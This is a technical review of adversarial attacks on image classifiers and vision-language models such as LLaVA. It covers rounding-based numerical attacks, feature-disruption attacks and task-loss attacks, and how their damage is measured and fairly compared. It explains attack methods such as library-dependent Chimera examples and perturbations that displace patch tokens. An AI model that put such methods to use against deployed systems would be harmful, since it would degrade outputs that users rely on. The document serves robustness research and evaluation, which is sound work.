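Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities directly by running the same prompts while varying the other prompts in each batch. In all four models they tested, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. Three of the models can read images, but Fu and colleagues gave them only text.

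Text classifiers show the same pattern. *Same Text, Different Prediction* examines 375 cases in which numerical differences changed the predicted label. Rechecking the 7.1% of predictions with the smallest lead over the runner-up label caught 95.2% of these cases, and rechecking 13.8% caught all of them, although these thresholds were chosen on the same data. With thresholds chosen on separate data, 22.45% of predictions had to be rechecked to catch all 44 changed labels.

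An attacker can exploit these near-ties. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) construct images, called Chimera examples, that the same float32 classifier labels differently depending on which software library multiplies its matrices. The attack first uses one library to move an image close to a decision boundary. It then assigns each library a different target label and adds up the resulting gradients, which push the image in different directions and keep it near the boundary. At every step, it rounds the image to valid 8-bit pixel values and checks whether the label differs between libraries.

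Rounding causes the damage in a Chimera example, where the input and the weights stay the same but a change in the arithmetic changes the answer. Shanmugavelu and colleagues describe an attack that also leaves the input unchanged. The attacker runs other work on the same graphics processor, chosen to push the order of additions towards one that causes a misclassification. They estimate that ignoring such hardware effects can overstate a model's robustness by up to 4.6%.

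Wong and colleagues' attack works at a much larger scale than rounding error. For pixel values between 0 and 1, float16 rounding changes a value by at most about 0.00024, whereas a budget of 16/255 allows a change of 0.063, or 257 times as much. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) show why this difference matters in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*. They perturbed the inputs of Llama-3.1-8B in float32, in directions where the model's Jacobian predicted either high or almost no sensitivity. When the perturbations had length $10^{-10}$, the model's response was nearly the same in every direction because rounding dominated, but at length 0.1 it broadly followed the Jacobian.

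Lower precision moves this transition to larger perturbations, so the float32 lengths do not apply directly to a float16 vision-language model. Islam and colleagues also leave multimodal models and the link to adversarial attacks for future work. Still, at 16/255 the attack damaged LLaVA's captions far more than random noise of the same size did. If rounding dominated the response, the two should have done about the same damage.

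### Tests that would separate the causes

The simplest improvement on the existing experiment is to rerun every image in float64 with reduced-precision modes switched off, using clean images, images from the numerical attack, and images from a feature attack at the same budget. If an image fails in float16 but recovers in float64, rounding may have caused the failure. The clean images show how often this happens without an attack, and the feature attack images show whether the numerical attack has any unusual effect.

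Such a replay should not rely only on freely written captions. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* finds that if a model's feedback loop is chaotic, even float64 rounding differences can grow until two runs have little in common. When both runs received the same recorded blends of tokens, the share of changed answers fell from 21% to 6%. The equivalent for a vision-language model is to feed both runs the same reference caption and compare their probabilities for each next token. Because both runs then have the same earlier words, any difference comes from the current step rather than building up through the caption.

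A researcher can also vary the rounding while keeping the weights and the image fixed. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) emulates different precisions in a small GPT-2 model. It also studies stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the average error zero. For a sum of $n$ terms, the error bound grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$ because random errors partly cancel. Running a model many times with stochastic rounding on one attacked image would show how much the model's answer depends on the rounding. If the answer were wrong in nearly every run and at every precision, functional sensitivity would be the likely cause.

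Averaging can do the same for internal features. Islam and colleagues measured how far Llama's output moved per unit of a tiny input change and got a figure above 900, although the maximum implied by its Jacobian is about 615. When they added even smaller random noise to the input and averaged over 100 runs, the figure settled near 600, so rounding had inflated the original measurement. If an attacked image's features stayed just as far from the clean image's features after averaging, rounding would not explain the displacement.

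To find out whether the attack makes the arithmetic less accurate, a researcher should measure relative error at each layer. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) writes the computed activations of layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{h}_\ell = h_\ell \circ (1 + \Delta h_\ell),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $\Delta h_\ell$ holds the relative errors. It then tracks how condition numbers enlarge or shrink these errors from one layer to the next. For an activation function $\phi$, the condition number is $|z\phi'(z)/\phi(z)|$. For tanh, this is close to 1 when $z$ is near zero and about 0.005 when $z = 4$, so pushing the input up can make the output more accurate in relative terms. A weighted sum behaves the other way when large terms nearly cancel, because a small error in each term can then be large compared with the result.

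Relative error is misleading for activations close to zero, where even a tiny error looks large. Möller and colleagues use units in the last place, which count how many representable numbers lie between two values. In float32, 1 and 1.0000001 are one unit apart, and so are 10,000,000 and 10,000,001. This measure does not rise just because activations grow, but it can also be large near zero. Also reporting the error divided by the norm of each layer's whole activation vector would guard against that problem.

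Another test would match the attack's displacement without its growth in magnitude. Let $z$ be a layer's clean features and $z'$ its features under the numerical attack. The researcher looks for a second perturbation, within the same pixel budget, whose features $z''$ satisfy

$$\|z'' - z\| = \|z' - z\| \quad \text{and} \quad \|z''\| = \|z\|.$$

Such features exist as long as the displacement is no more than twice the length of $z$, though a perturbation within the budget may not be able to produce them. If the two perturbations do equal damage, the damage doesn't depend on the growth in magnitude. If the matched perturbation does less, either magnitude or direction could be responsible, since moving features the same distance in different directions can have opposite effects. The test therefore needs several matched perturbations per image. It should also run in both float16 and float64,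 because magnitude can cause harm without rounding.

Adapting Möller and colleagues' search to number formats could provide positive evidence for a separate numerical failure. The attacker would assign different target answers to the float16 and float64 versions of one vision-language model and search for an image on which the two versions disagree. If the search succeeded on most images within a small pixel budget, and the float64 answers stayed correct, then rounding would be causing the float16 errors.

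## What does each attack do to activations and outputs?

Rounding error explains little or none of the damage in LLaVA, so any difference between the three kinds of attack should lie in which activations they move and how far. The size of the pixel change is a poor predictor of either. Mei and colleagues compared their patch-token attack with M-Attack, a black-box method, on 500 images. M-Attack changed the pixels about 3.5 times as much in Euclidean distance, yet moved the features of the vision encoder CLIP less. The features had a cosine similarity to the clean features of 0.55 after M-Attack and 0.44 after the patch-token attack.

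### The first encoder layer

Wong and colleagues published activation maps from the first layer of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's vision encoder for clean, sign-method, PGD and numerical-attack inputs. The sign method and PGD distort the map in particular places, while the numerical attack changes it diffusely across the whole image. They interpret this difference as evidence of a fundamentally different mechanism.

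The maps are weak evidence for that because they come from one layer of one model and do not measure how concentrated each change is. Wong and colleagues do not give the loss or budget used for the sign-method and PGD images, so the attacks may also differ in strength.

The numerical objective would produce a diffuse map in any case, because it rewards larger activations everywhere, including in the first layer. A task loss rewards a change in the first layer only if that change eventually affects the answer. The right comparison would be with a feature attack that also acts on every layer, such as the Feature Disruptive Attack, but the maps do not include one.

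More than twenty encoder layers follow the first, and they can shrink a disturbance as well as enlarge it. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) follows targeted attacks from layer to layer with auxiliary models that estimate, from one layer's features, how likely the image is to belong to a class. For a target class $y_t$, it defines the disruption at layer $l$ as

$$p\big(y_t \mid f_l(x+\delta)\big) - p\big(y_t \mid f_l(x)\big).$$

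Attacks on the earliest layers disrupted those layers most and deeper ones less, so a map of the first layer can't show what reaches the last one. A more informative measure would be the share of the total change that falls on the most affected tenth of the patches, computed at every layer and over many images.

### What a task-loss attack leaves in deep features

Ganeshan and colleagues claim that task-loss attacks leave much of an image's content in its deep features. To test this, they ran PGD with a loss that pushes the image away from the predicted class, a margin loss, and a loss that pulls the image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. They gave these three attacks and their own feature attack the same budget of 8/255 and ten steps, and averaged the results over 1,000 images.

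At layer after layer of PNASNet, an image classifier, the feature attack moved the activations much further from their clean values, as measured by cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). The last layer before the logits was also measured in two other networks.

| Attack | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, away from the predicted class | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| PGD, margin loss | 0.37 | 0.41 |
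| PGD, towards the least likely class | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 0.81 | 0.55 |

*Cosine distance between clean and attacked features just before the logits.*

These features are averages of non-negative activations, so the distance can't exceed 1. PGD moves them a long way on that scale, and in Inception-v3 it moves them almost as far as the feature attack does. The claim therefore can't mean that a task-loss attack leaves deep features unchanged.

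The main evidence that content survives in a PGD-attacked image's features is still the picture that Ganeshan and colleagues reconstructed from them, which resembled the clean image. That alone proves little, because the attacked image also resembles the clean one and has exactly those features. The comparison with the feature attack is more convincing, because an image under that attack also resembles the clean one, but the picture reconstructed from its features does not.

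Image captioning is a more practical test. Ganeshan and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception-v3 and gave the perturbed images to Show-and-Tell, a captioning system whose encoder started as the same network. When PGD pushed images away from their predicted class, the captions kept 46% of their clean CIDEr score. After the feature attack they kept 5%, close to the 3% that Show-and-Tell scores on white noise. Yet the two attacks moved Inception-v3's last features by similar cosine distances, 0.51 and 0.55. Cosine distance evidently leaves out much of what determines whether another task can still use the features.

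PGD's weakness here may partly be a failure to transfer, because Show-and-Tell's encoder had been trained for another two million steps. But when Ganeshan and colleagues attacked with white-box access to the captioning system, PGD still left 33% of the caption score, while the feature attack left 4%. The claim holds in a narrower form, which is that a task-loss attack displaces deep features considerably but often leaves them partly usable for another task.

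### From the encoder into the language model

In a vision-language model, the displaced patch tokens go through the alignment layer. Mei and colleagues measured the displacement before and after that layer and found that it grew with the budget at both points. Attacking the class token produced much smaller displacements than attacking the patch tokens, both before and after the layer, as their theory predicts.

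Another of their measurements shows that a larger displacement need not do more harm. They tracked how far patch tokens moved from their clean values over 100 attack steps, using standard CLIP and FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks. Perturbations computed against FARE moved standard CLIP's tokens further than perturbations computed against standard CLIP. But in a separate test at 8/255, LLaVA's caption score was 38.7 under the FARE perturbations and 3.7 under those computed on standard CLIP. The mismatch may arise because the attack minimises cosine similarity, which depends on direction, while the tracking recorded differences in value, which can be large even when the direction changes little.

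There is less evidence about what happens inside the language model. Mei and colleagues took the vector of the first visual token at each layer, from 0 to 32, and plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two. For clean images, the layers form distinct clusters that spread out with depth. For attacked images, the points scatter widely and the layers lose their relative positions.

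The plot shows that the disturbance persists through the language model but gives little idea of its size. t-SNE tries to keep close neighbours together but does not preserve larger distances, so the spread of points cannot be compared between plots. The choice of token also limits what the plot shows, because a token in LLaVA's language model can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first visual token receives nothing from the other patches or the user's question, so its path shows what happens to one displaced vector before the model combines it with the rest of the image.

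Another experiment gives better evidence of where the damage arises. Mei and colleagues extended their objective to include the language model's hidden states as well as the encoder's output. At 4/255, the caption score on COCO was 7.3 with the extended attack and 7.1 without it. On Flickr30k, another captioning dataset, it was 5.4 with and 6.3 without. The extended attack took almost four times as long. Once the encoder's output is badly displaced, also attacking the hidden states apparently adds little. But the caption scores were already close to zero, so the experiment could not have revealed a large gain.

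### Does attention shift?

Silva and colleagues designed their attack to shift the encoder's attention, and their attention maps from before and after the attack show the focus moving from the important parts of the image to less relevant ones. Because their loss rewards this shift, the maps confirm that the optimiser worked, but they do not show whether other attacks move attention in the same way.

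The effect on outputs depends on which part of the computation is attacked. On one vision transformer, attacking only the embeddings changed 97.9% of class labels, while attacking only attention changed 86.4%. Attacking attention did more harm to segmentation and depth estimation, which depend on where things are in the image.

Mei and colleagues report how much attention the language model's output tokens give to the image and to the user's instruction. When LLaVA writes a caption, the image tokens receive 0.10 and the instruction tokens 0.35. When it answers a question, they receive 0.08 and 0.47. Question answering suffers less from the same displaced features, and these figures suggest this is because the model relies more on the question, which the attacker has not changed. However, the difference in attention to the image is small, and a high attention weight does not prove that a token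 influenced the answer. The figures also compare two tasks, so they do not show that an attack draws attention away from the image.

### How far the correct label falls

To measure how an attack changes a classifier's output beyond the top label, Ganeshan and colleagues rank all the classes by score before and after the attack and record two numbers for every image whose label changed. Old Label's New Rank is the original label's position after the attack, and New Label's Old Rank is the new label's position before it. Suppose an attack changes an image's label from "hound" to "terrier". If "terrier" ranked second before the attack and "hound" ranks second after it, both numbers are 2, and the mistake is about as small as it can be.

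Their main test used ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a budget of 4/255 and five steps.

| Attack | ResNet-152: new label's old rank | ResNet-152: old label's new rank | Inception-v3: new label's old rank | Inception-v3: old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, away from the predicted class | 21 | 247 | 62 | 525 |
| PGD, margin loss | 5 | 22 | 22 | 64 |
| PGD, towards the least likely class | 594 | 90 | 599 | 92 |
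| Feature Disruptive Attack | 413 | 380 | 550 | 669 |

*Average ranks among 1,000 classes for images whose label changed.*

The attacks' objectives explain these ranks. With a margin loss, a class that already scored close to the correct one usually becomes the top prediction, and the correct class stays near the top. Pulling the image towards the least likely class produces an unrelated label but does less to lower the original one, which falls only to about 90th place. If this attack had always reached its target, the new label's average rank before the attack would have been 1,000. The actual average was about 600, so many images ended up in some other class.

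Only the feature attack scores high on both measures. Its new labels have average old ranks of 413 and 550. A label drawn at random from the other 999 classes would have an average old rank of 501, so the new labels are almost unrelated to the network's ranking of classes for the clean image.

The table also shows a limit to the claim about surviving content. On Inception-v3, ordinary PGD pushes the original label down to 525th place, which is about chance level. The feature attack pushes it below chance, to 669th, so the features provide evidence against the correct class rather than merely lacking evidence for it. A low rank therefore doesn't necessarily mean that information about the original class is lost.

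Averages can also hide a few extreme cases. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) counts the images for which the original label has left the top $K$ places:

$$\mathrm{FR@}K = \frac{\text{number of images whose original label now ranks below } K}{\text{number of images}}.$$

With $K=1$ this is the usual fooling rate, the share of labels that changed. Ganeshan and colleagues plotted a similar curve for four networks, and their attack kept a clear lead at high values of $K$, so its lead in average rank does not come from a handful of images.

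### Broken masks and wrong captions

Pulfer and colleagues compare the attacks on one photograph, using a classifier and a segmentation head that share a small DINOv2 backbone. An attack on one task's loss mainly damages that task's output, while the task-agnostic attack both changes the label and damages the segmentation mask.

In Silva and colleagues' experiments, task-agnostic and task-targeted attacks damaged segmentation almost equally. The average overlap between predicted and true regions, as a share of their combined area, fell from 0.42 on clean images to 0.010 after an attack on the segmentation loss and 0.008 after their task-agnostic attack on attention. Both scores are so low that they can't be used to tell which objective was attacked. The difference was larger for depth maps, where attacking the depth loss raised the error from 0.49 to 2.60, while the attention attack raised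 it to 1.50.

Captions fail in more varied ways. Mei and colleagues compared their attack on patch tokens with APGD on the caption loss of LLaVA-1.5-7B. After APGD, the captions were wrong but often kept the original sentence structure or part of the scene, such as something being in the water, running or spraying water. After the patch-token attack, the captions for the same three pictures mentioned a table and a bear in the first, food in the second and a game controller in the third. Ganeshan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in image classifiers six years earlier.

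Some of the errors in Silva and colleagues' examples are vaguer. They tested the captioning model BLIP-2 with images from SGA and Co-Attack, two methods that push the representations of an image and its matching text apart. Under both methods, BLIP-2 still described one image as a skier on a snowy slope. Other captions became generic, such as a plate of food on a table, which may be true of the photograph but still score badly. Their own attention attack produced captions about grapes in a glass of water and a painting of a woman with a flower in her hair. In one case, BLIP-2's caption kept repeating that the picture was a black and white image of a black and white image.

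Except for loops like that one, the sentences usually stay fluent. At 4/255, Mei and colleagues' attack cut LLaVA's score on SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions, by 87%. ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in a human caption, fell by only 46%, to 30.7. Show-and-Tell's captions for white noise have a ROUGE-L score of 29.3, so most of LLaVA's remaining score may come from wording that is common to captions in general.

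The numerical attack also produces fluent errors:

| Model | Clean image | Under the numerical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | A dessert with a caramel design | Food that looks like steak with vegetables |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | A woman holding a dog in a field | A woman holding a gun and a goat |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | A calico cat drinking from a tap | A goat washing its face in a bathroom sink |
| Janus-Pro-1B | Friends playing football on a beach | Workers in a field shaping clay |
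| Idefics3-8B, asked which town this is | Burnaby | Newark |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, asked which clothing brand is on a sign | Uniqlo | H&M |

*Examples from Wong and colleagues at a budget of 16/255, with captions shortened.*

In many of these errors, the output still matches part of the scene. The cake becomes another plate of food, the woman is still holding an animal, and the goat is still at a sink. When the model answers a question, its wrong answer is usually in the right category, such as another town or another brand, because the model can infer the type of answer from the question alone.

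Wong and colleagues chose these examples, and the average effect is smaller, at least in LLaVA. They compared generated captions with human ones using Sentence-BERT, a model that measures similarity in meaning. LLaVA's average similarity fell from 0.650 on clean images to 0.563 under the numerical attack, while Idefics3's fell from 0.616 to 0.403. Random noise lowered each model's average by at most 0.01.

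### Can the output reveal the kind of attack?

A single wrong output isn't enough to identify its cause. If a model reads "Burnaby" on a sign as "Newark", the cause could be a task-loss attack that lowered the probability of "Burnaby", a feature attack that scrambled the model's representation of the sign, or a numerical attack. It could also be an ordinary mistake, since vision-language models misread clean photographs too.

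A defender who has a classifier's full scores for both the clean and the attacked image can infer something about the type of attack. A close rival in first place with the original label just behind it suggests a margin loss, while an unrelated class in first place with the original label hundreds of places down suggests a feature attack. The choice of network can make this pattern less clear, as it does for PGD on Inception-v3. The clean image is also rarely available when an attacked one arrives.

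A collection of captions may not reliably show whether the attacker used a task loss. Captions tend to keep more of the scene after a task-loss attack, but a weak feature attack can also leave much of the scene intact and so could easily look like one. Some of the numerical examples, for instance, keep a sink or a plate of food, as the task-loss captions do, although the attack uses no task loss. Most of the numerical examples also come from models other than LLaVA, and all of them use a budget at least four times as large as the one in Mei and colleagues' main tests.

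A researcher could separate the effect of an attack's type from that of its strength by attacking the same images in the same model with each objective, adjusting the budgets until the average caption scores match, and asking readers who do not know the objective to sort the captions. If readers could not tell the numerical attack's captions from those of a feature attack, the outputs would not support calling numerical instability a separate failure mode.

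## How is the damage measured, and what makes a comparison fair?

Damage can be measured in ways other than an average caption score, and the choice of measure can decide which attack looks stronger. The traditional measure is the attack success rate, the share of images on which an attack achieves its aim. An untargeted attack on a classifier aims to change the label, so each image is either a success or a failure. The success rate suits a task-loss attack because the task defines success.

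A task-agnostic attack has no single target task that defines success. Its success rate on a classifier can't tell us whether the same images also break segmentation, and segmentation masks and captions can be partly right, so they don't fit a simple count of successes and failures. Pulfer and colleagues therefore measure how far an attack lowers the usual score for each of several tasks. They use accuracy for classification and question answering, region overlap for segmentation, average precision for image retrieval, and four word-overlap scores for captions. These scores have different scales, so a ten-point loss on one task can't be compared directly with a ten-point loss on another.

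### Relative efficiency

Pulfer and colleagues put the tasks on one scale by dividing each loss by the loss that the task's own task-loss attack causes. They call the result relative efficiency:

$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{s_{\text{attack}} - s_{\text{clean}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $s$ is the task's score, and the reference is the task-loss attack on that task. A harmless perturbation gets 0%, and one that does as much damage as the reference gets 100%.

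For example, their classifier on the small DINOv2 model scores 96.3% on clean images and 0.0% under its own task-loss attack. A perturbation computed on the segmentation loss leaves it at 40.6%. Its relative efficiency on classification is therefore

$$100 \times \frac{40.6 - 96.3}{0.0 - 96.3} \approx 58\%.$$

The formula also works for error measures that rise with damage, because the numerator and the denominator both change sign.

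Values above 100% are possible. On the next larger DINOv2 model, segmentation scores 80.8 on clean images, 8.9 under its own task-loss attack and 7.5 under the feature attack on patch tokens, so the feature attack causes 102% of the task-loss attack's drop. A perfect task-loss attack would find the most damaging perturbation in the budget, so this result shows that the task-loss attack was not optimal. PGD may have stopped at a poor maximum, or the loss it raised may not match the overlap score exactly. Part of the excess could also come from rounding the attacked images to valid pixel values, which moves each perturbation slightly off its target size.

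When two attacks are close, the choice of reference score can change which one appears stronger. Pulfer and colleagues report two scores for the segmentation attack on the small model, 9.2 and 11.8, in set-ups they describe as identical. The feature attack reduces the score to 11.6, so its relative efficiency is 97% if the reference is 9.2 and just over 100% if it is 11.8. Differences of a few points near 100% are therefore too small to rank the attacks.

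The ratio is also unreliable when the reference attack barely works, because the denominator is small and chance variation in the scores can produce almost any percentage. If both attacks push the score close to its minimum, the ratio approaches 100% even though one attack might be much stronger at a smaller budget.

### What counts as an equal budget

A limit on each pixel does not fix the overall size of a perturbation. Under a limit of 8/255, one attack might change every colour value by 8 levels and another might change most of them by 2. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the overall size instead. If $r$ is the root-mean-square change in 255ths of the pixel range, then

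$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{r},$$

in decibels, and a higher value means a fainter perturbation.

Pulfer and colleagues aim for a PSNR of 40 dB in all their main comparisons, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.55 on the 0–255 scale. They also cap each value's change at 8/255, since PSNR alone would let an attacker concentrate the change in a few conspicuous pixels. The 40 dB target is much stricter than the cap, because a perturbation that used the full 8/255 everywhere would have about ten times the mean squared error.

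| Budget | Largest root-mean-square change, in levels | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 42.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 2.55 | 40 dB |
| 4/255 | 4 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 8 | 30.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 16 | 24.0 dB |

*How limits on each pixel compare with a limit on overall size.*

Wong and colleagues' budget of 16/255 permits perturbations more than six times as large as those at 40 dB. Comparing their scores directly with those of Pulfer and colleagues would reflect the size of the perturbations as well as the quality of the attacks.

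Random noise can be smaller than an attack held to the same limit. Uniform noise between −16 and 16 levels has a root-mean-square size of 9.2 levels, while an attack that pushes most values to the limit comes close to 16. Wong and colleagues' Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or 25.5 levels, before they bound it. If they bound it by clipping values to the limit, its root-mean-square size is about 13 levels. A stricter baseline would move every value by exactly 16 levels, up or down at random, which matches the largest size the attack can have.

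### What each score misses

CIDEr compares a caption with several human captions by counting shared sequences of one to four words. It gives more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset, so matching "caramel" counts for more than matching "a plate of". CIDEr-D, the version that Wong and colleagues use, also penalises differences in length. This penalty alone removes about 29% of the score if a caption is five words longer than the human one. The usual software multiplies the result by 10, so scores can exceed 1. Mei and colleagues multiply by a further 100, so LLaVA's clean score of 115.5 in their paper is nearly the same as its 1.14 in Wong and colleagues' paper.

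Because CIDEr counts matching words, a correct paraphrase can score low, and a false caption can score high if it shares many words with a true one. Changes in style can also affect the score. In Wong and colleagues' main test, Gaussian noise raised Janus-Pro-1B's COCO caption score from 0.466 to 0.519, while the numerical attack lowered it to 0.454. That is a drop of 3% from the score on clean images, but 13% from the score on noisy ones. The noise probably did not make the captions more accurate, since their similarity in meaning to the human captions hardly changed.

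For question answering, the standard accuracy measure compares the model's answer with those of ten people. If $m$ of them gave exactly the same answer as the model, the model scores $\min(m/3,\,1)$. Before matching, the software removes articles and most punctuation and converts number words to digits, but it does not count synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" as a match.

Wong and colleagues suggest that this strictness may explain why their attack appears to do little damage to question answering. Strict scoring can overstate or understate damage. If the model says "sofa" on the clean image and "couch" under attack, accuracy may fall although the meaning has not changed. If it says "couch" on the clean image and "table" under attack, both answers may score zero, so accuracy does not reflect the damage.

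Accuracy can also stay high because a model that can't process the image properly can still guess many answers correctly. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked PaliGemma at 35 dB, its accuracy was still 67.5% on yes-or-no questions, but 28.5% on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. Random guessing would get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right, so averaging accuracy across the two types makes the attack look weaker than it is.

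Sentence-embedding similarity does not require an exact match. Sentence-BERT compares two texts by turning each into a vector and taking the cosine of the angle between them, so a paraphrase can score highly. On VQAv2, this measure showed damage to LLaVA that accuracy did not. The numerical attack lowered similarity from 0.731 to 0.692, but accuracy only from 0.747 to 0.746.

However, texts on the same subject can have similar vectors even when one is false. POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture, gives a rough idea of how lenient the measure is. Suppose a correct yes-or-no answer has a similarity of 1 and a wrong one has a similarity of $w$. With accuracy $a$, the average similarity is $a + (1-a)w$. Idefics3's clean scores on POPE are 0.840 for accuracy and 0.890 for similarity, so $w$ is about 0.31, and its scores under the numerical attack give the same value.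 An answer that is the opposite of the truth therefore still gets almost a third of the full score.

Wong and colleagues also misreport this measure in parts of their text. They give Idefics3's loss on VQAv2 as 1.4%, but their table shows a fall from 0.756 to 0.614, or 19%.

Since these measures err in different ways, a large drop on all of them is better evidence than a drop on one. Scoring captions from other images would also help show how much similarity remains when a caption is unrelated to the picture.

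### Ordinary image edits are easy to beat

An attack can do more damage than every harmless-looking edit and still be weak. Pulfer and colleagues applied eleven ordinary edits to images before giving them to the small DINOv2 model, including these:

| Change to the image | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Greyscale | 96.3 | 81.3 |
| Horizontal flip | 95.9 | 81.3 |
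| Contrast doubled | 95.8 | 80.9 |
| Brightness doubled | 95.3 | 81.2 |
| Resized to 98 × 98 pixels | 88.5 | 61.3 |
| Rotated by 90° | 88.5 | 65.7 |
| Vertical flip | 87.9 | 61.0 |
| Task-loss attack on the task | 0.0 | 11.8 |

*Classification accuracy and segmentation overlap, both in per cent, after edits and after an attack.*

Many of these edits change the pixels far more than a 40 dB attack does. Doubling the brightness alters almost every value and is obvious to any viewer, yet it lowers the classifier's accuracy by one point. The vertical flip, the most harmful edit for classification, has a relative efficiency of about 9%. A hypothetical attack that left accuracy at 85% would do more damage than any of the eleven edits but have a relative efficiency of only 12%.

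Random noise is a similarly weak baseline, for the geometric reasons that Fawzi and colleagues gave. Wong and colleagues nevertheless compare their attack only with clean and noisy images. They argue that the failure mode is distinct and previously unexamined, so comparing it with noise shows how it differs. But this assumes the difference that a comparison with a feature attack would test.

### Rules for a fair comparison

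The best-known rules for this kind of experiment were written for testing defences, where a badly run attack makes the defence look strong. When a researcher compares two attacks, the same mistake makes one of them look weak, so most of the rules still apply. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a checklist of common mistakes in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but warn that following it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation.

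A fair comparison holds every attack to the same stated budget and compares results image by image. For each image, the researcher should record the most damaging result from any attack before averaging over images. This average shows what an attacker who can choose between attacks would achieve. The per-image results also show whether two attacks with equal averages break the same images.

They advise running each attack until more steps stop helping, and checking this by doubling the steps. This is stricter than giving every attack the same number of steps, which can favour the attack that converges faster. Mei and colleagues found that 10 steps of their patch-token attack already removed 84.4% of the score and that 50 were nearly as good as 100, so a ten-step comparison could favour it over slower attacks.

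Each attack also needs its own tuning. Carlini and colleagues report that settings such as the step size can change success rates by an order of magnitude, and that at least ten random starting points have proved effective. They recommend trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image to check whether the gradient attack has missed an easy adversarial example. A single draw of noise is a much weaker test. They also recommend testing any new attack on models known to be breakable, because it is easy to design an attack that never works.

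Their checklist omits two sensible rules. They suggest trying a defence on other kinds of data, such as audio, but not on several tasks that share one backbone, which matters mainly for task-agnostic attacks. The checklist also has no item on statistical uncertainty. An accuracy of 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between attacks mean little unless both are tested on the same questions.

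In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences and broke every one at least partly, even though almost all had already been tested with attacks adapted to them. They used existing techniques with better choices of loss and optimiser.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six tests to detect automatically when an attack's optimisation has gone wrong, and tries them on more than 15 models. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluation has become harder since the field turned to language models, because a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure.

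The three main papers compared here each follow some of the rules:

| Rule | Mei and colleagues | Pulfer and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 500 under attack, full datasets for clean scores | Yes | Yes, 500 per dataset |
| Budget | 2/255 and 4/255 | 40 dB, capped at 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | 100, but 1,000 for two rival encoder attacks | 50 | 100 |
| Adversarial baselines | Encoder attacks and task-loss attacks | Each task's own loss | None |
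| Noise or ordinary edits | Not in the main comparison | Eleven edits | Uniform and Gaussian noise |
| Several tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Variation between runs | Not in the main results | Not in the main results | Standard deviation over three runs |

*How three papers compare attacks in their main experiments.*

Mei and colleagues measured clean and attacked scores on different sets of images. This would be a serious flaw if the differences in score were small, but it can't explain a caption score falling from 115.5 to about 10. They also compare a version of their attack at 8/255 with VT-Attack, whose listed scores match its scores at 4/255. The fair comparison is with their own 4/255 version, which still lowers caption scores more than VT-Attack does but is level with it on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in images.

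### When a larger budget brings no more damage

The 2019 guidelines also include a check that runs the attack at different perturbation budgets, which takes only a few extra runs. Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 64/255, so the most harmful perturbation at the larger budget must do at least as much harm. If an attack's success falls as the budget grows, Carlini and colleagues conclude that the attack is probably flawed. They also expect a very large budget to reduce a classifier to guessing, since changing each pixel by up to half its range can turn any picture plain grey.

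Wong and colleagues varied the budget of their numerical attack on LLaVA-v1.5-7B:

| Budget, in 255ths | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, numerical attack | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.947 | 0.912 | 0.917 | 0.899 |
| COCO captions, Gaussian noise | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| VQAv2 questions, numerical attack | 0.771 | 0.724 | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.710 | 0.712 |
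| VQAv2 questions, Gaussian noise | 0.771 | 0.768 | 0.778 | 0.779 | 0.762 | 0.773 |

*CIDEr-D scores for captions and accuracy for questions as the budget grows.*

About 71% of the total loss on captions occurs by a budget of 4/255. Quadrupling the budget from 16/255 to 64/255 lowers the score by only 0.013, well within the standard deviation of 0.04 at the largest budget. The slight rises in between are also too small to be meaningful. The score therefore plateaus at about 72% of the clean caption score.

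An attacker can damage this model beyond the plateau. Mei and colleagues also found that their attack levelled off, at 8/255, but by then LLaVA's caption score was 5.5, about 5% of its clean value, and could hardly fall further. Pulfer and colleagues' feature attack on PaliGemma also passes the check. Its caption score fell from 131.4 on clean images to 33.0 at 45 dB, 16.4 at 40 dB and 3.6 at 35 dB.

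Two of the mistakes that Tramèr and colleagues describe could produce a plateau so far from the minimum. One is using an optimiser too weak to find the better maxima that the larger budget allows. The step size is probably large enough, because the attack can reach the 64/255 limit in 26 of its 100 steps if each step moves a value by the stated 0.01, or 2.55 levels. But the attack could still stall if gradients round to zero in float16 or if it reaches a poor local maximum.

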